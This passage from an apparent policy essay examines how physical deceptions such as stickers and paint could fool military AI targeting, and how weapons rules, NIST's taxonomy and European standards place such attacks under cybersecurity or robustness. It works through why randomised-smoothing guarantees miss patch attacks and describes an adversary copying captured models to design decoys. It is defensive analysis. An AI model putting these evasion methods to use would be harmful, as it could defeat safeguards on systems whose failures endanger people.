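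Defences designed for machine learning also have limits. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning discusses several, including randomised smoothing, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose that label wins with probability *p* and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. Then no change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the label:

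*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, *R* is about 1.16.

Suppose a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels of a colour image that measures 224 by 224, and shifts each colour value it covers by 0.5. Each pixel has three colour values, so the sticker alters 1,200 of them, and the size of the change is 0.5 × √1,200, or about 17.3. This is 15 times the guaranteed limit, although the sticker covers less than 1 per cent of the image. The guarantee is correct, but it was designed for faint changes spread over the whole image. Other methods give guarantees against patches up to a stated size, but an enemy can use a larger patch.

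A model that a sticker defeats could therefore meet a requirement that a weapon have "certified robustness". NIST's taxonomy helps a contract writer be more exact by classifying attacks according to the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and the stage of learning at which they occur. "Evasion by a printed patch of up to one square metre, with full knowledge of the model" is a much better test condition than "adversarial attacks". The taxonomy provides terms for describing attacks but does not set a passing score.

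### The case for calling it cybersecurity

There are good reasons to keep deception within cybersecurity. Security specialists assume an intelligent opponent who looks for the weakest point, whereas safety engineers traditionally calculate how often parts fail by chance. Security teams already use mock attackers, keep lists of known weaknesses and repeat their tests when threats change. They also have budgets and the authority to keep an unsafe system off a network. A new office for adversarial machine learning would have to acquire all of this.

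The controls also support each other. Encryption and tamper-resistant hardware make it harder for an enemy to steal a drone's model and gain the full knowledge of it that Woo and Lee assumed. These protections do not remove the danger, because a pattern designed against one model sometimes works against another.

When a weapon passes its cybersecurity tests, officials may wrongly treat the result as evidence that it resists deception. Military texts differ in how well they guard against this mistake.

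| Text | How it places hacking and deceptive inputs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva principle, 2019 | Together, as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" | A state can consider network security and overlook paint |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Separately, with cybersecurity duties and a paragraph on robust AI | Passing cyber tests leaves the duty on adversarial attacks unmet |
| British JSP 936 | Misleading inputs within security analyses, and unusual inputs under robustness | Two teams may examine the same trick, or each may leave it to the other |
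| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Cyber threats alongside manipulation of data, models and outputs | A broad reading covers paint, but a narrow one does not |

The American approach of separating the two duties is the safest of these, because meeting one does not satisfy the other. The US test manual strengthens this separation by requiring live-fire tests to include evasion. JSP 936 could achieve the same result if it made one named person responsible for physical deception.

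Other American rules treat the subject as a matter of cybersecurity. In 2025 the Pentagon issued a guide to tailoring its cybersecurity risk management for AI. In the underlying process, officials select security controls, have them assessed and then authorise a system to operate. A system without authorisation should not run on the department's networks. But a control usually describes a safeguard the programme has in place, such as restricted access to training data, and not how often a decoy fools the finished weapon.

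Congress took a similar approach in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. It told the department to write a policy on the security of AI and machine learning, and to develop a security framework for AI suppliers. The threats listed in the act, such as model tampering, prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and attacks through suppliers, mostly reach a model through software or text. These threats matter a great deal for a chatbot that helps to plan operations, but the older and shorter wording in Directive 3000.09 is more relevant to a drone's camera.

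Neither approach uses vulnerability as a reason for human control. The European standards do not either. They cover human oversight in a separate standard, and CEN-CENELEC states that its cybersecurity draft does not replace that standard. Civilian regulators, like most defence ministries, want a system to resist attack and a person to supervise it, but they do not require evidence that the person would notice an attack.

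### What could transfer to weapons

The draft European standard is the easiest civilian rule for militaries to adopt. It is written for high-risk civilian systems, but CEN-CENELEC allows its use for other systems, so a defence ministry could require it in a weapons contract without any change to the AI Act. National standards bodies from 28 of NATO's 32 members belong to CEN and CENELEC; the exceptions are the United States, Canada, Albania and Montenegro. NATO has announced no finished certification standard of its own and could start from this one.

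The ministry would have to set the values itself, including the maximum rate of wrong engagements. It should also drop the clause that accepts alternative measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable". That clause keeps useful civilian products from being banned because a test is immature, but when a test for a weapon is missing, it is better to restrict where commanders may use the weapon.

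Civilian risk assessments do not transfer to military use because they assume a different attacker. CEN-CENELEC defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the damage and its probability. Suppose a pattern fools a vehicle detector half the time. If somebody tries it on a traffic camera on 1 day in 10,000, the camera will be fooled about once in 55 years, and the provider may reasonably accept the risk. On a drone over a battlefield, the enemy might try it on every second mission, so the same detector would be fooled on one mission in four, which is 5,000 times the camera's rate.

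A state also has far more resources than a vandal or a criminal. It can capture several drones, copy their models, test thousands of deceptive designs against them and save the best one for an important battle. Civilian providers have to consider "foreseeable misuse", but few would plan for a military opponent that has its own laboratory and is permitted by the law of war to deceive their systems.

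The presumption of conformity would also be a poor fit for weapons. It makes sense for a company that needs to know in advance whether it may sell a product. Applied to a drone, it would require an overstretched test office to prove that the drone was easy to fool. The burden of proof should stay with the military service that wants the drone, because the service has the model, the data and the money.

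Disclosure is the hardest part of the civilian rules to copy. Customers, authorities and competitors can read a civilian provider's instructions for use and may notice a false claim. An army has to keep such information from the enemy, but the people who most need it are on its own side. A classified sheet for each commander could list which deceptions the weapon was tested against, how often they succeeded and which ones nobody tried. This would give the commander some of the knowledge that the ICRC considers necessary for a lawful attack.

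Limited outside assessment is possible even for secret military systems. A ministry could ask specialists with security clearance, from another service or an allied country, to attack the model before it is fielded and report to someone who does not need the weapon. They would see less than a civilian regulator can, and the public would not see their results. This would still be a stricter check than a provider's own assessment, which is all that the AI Act requires for many civilian systems.
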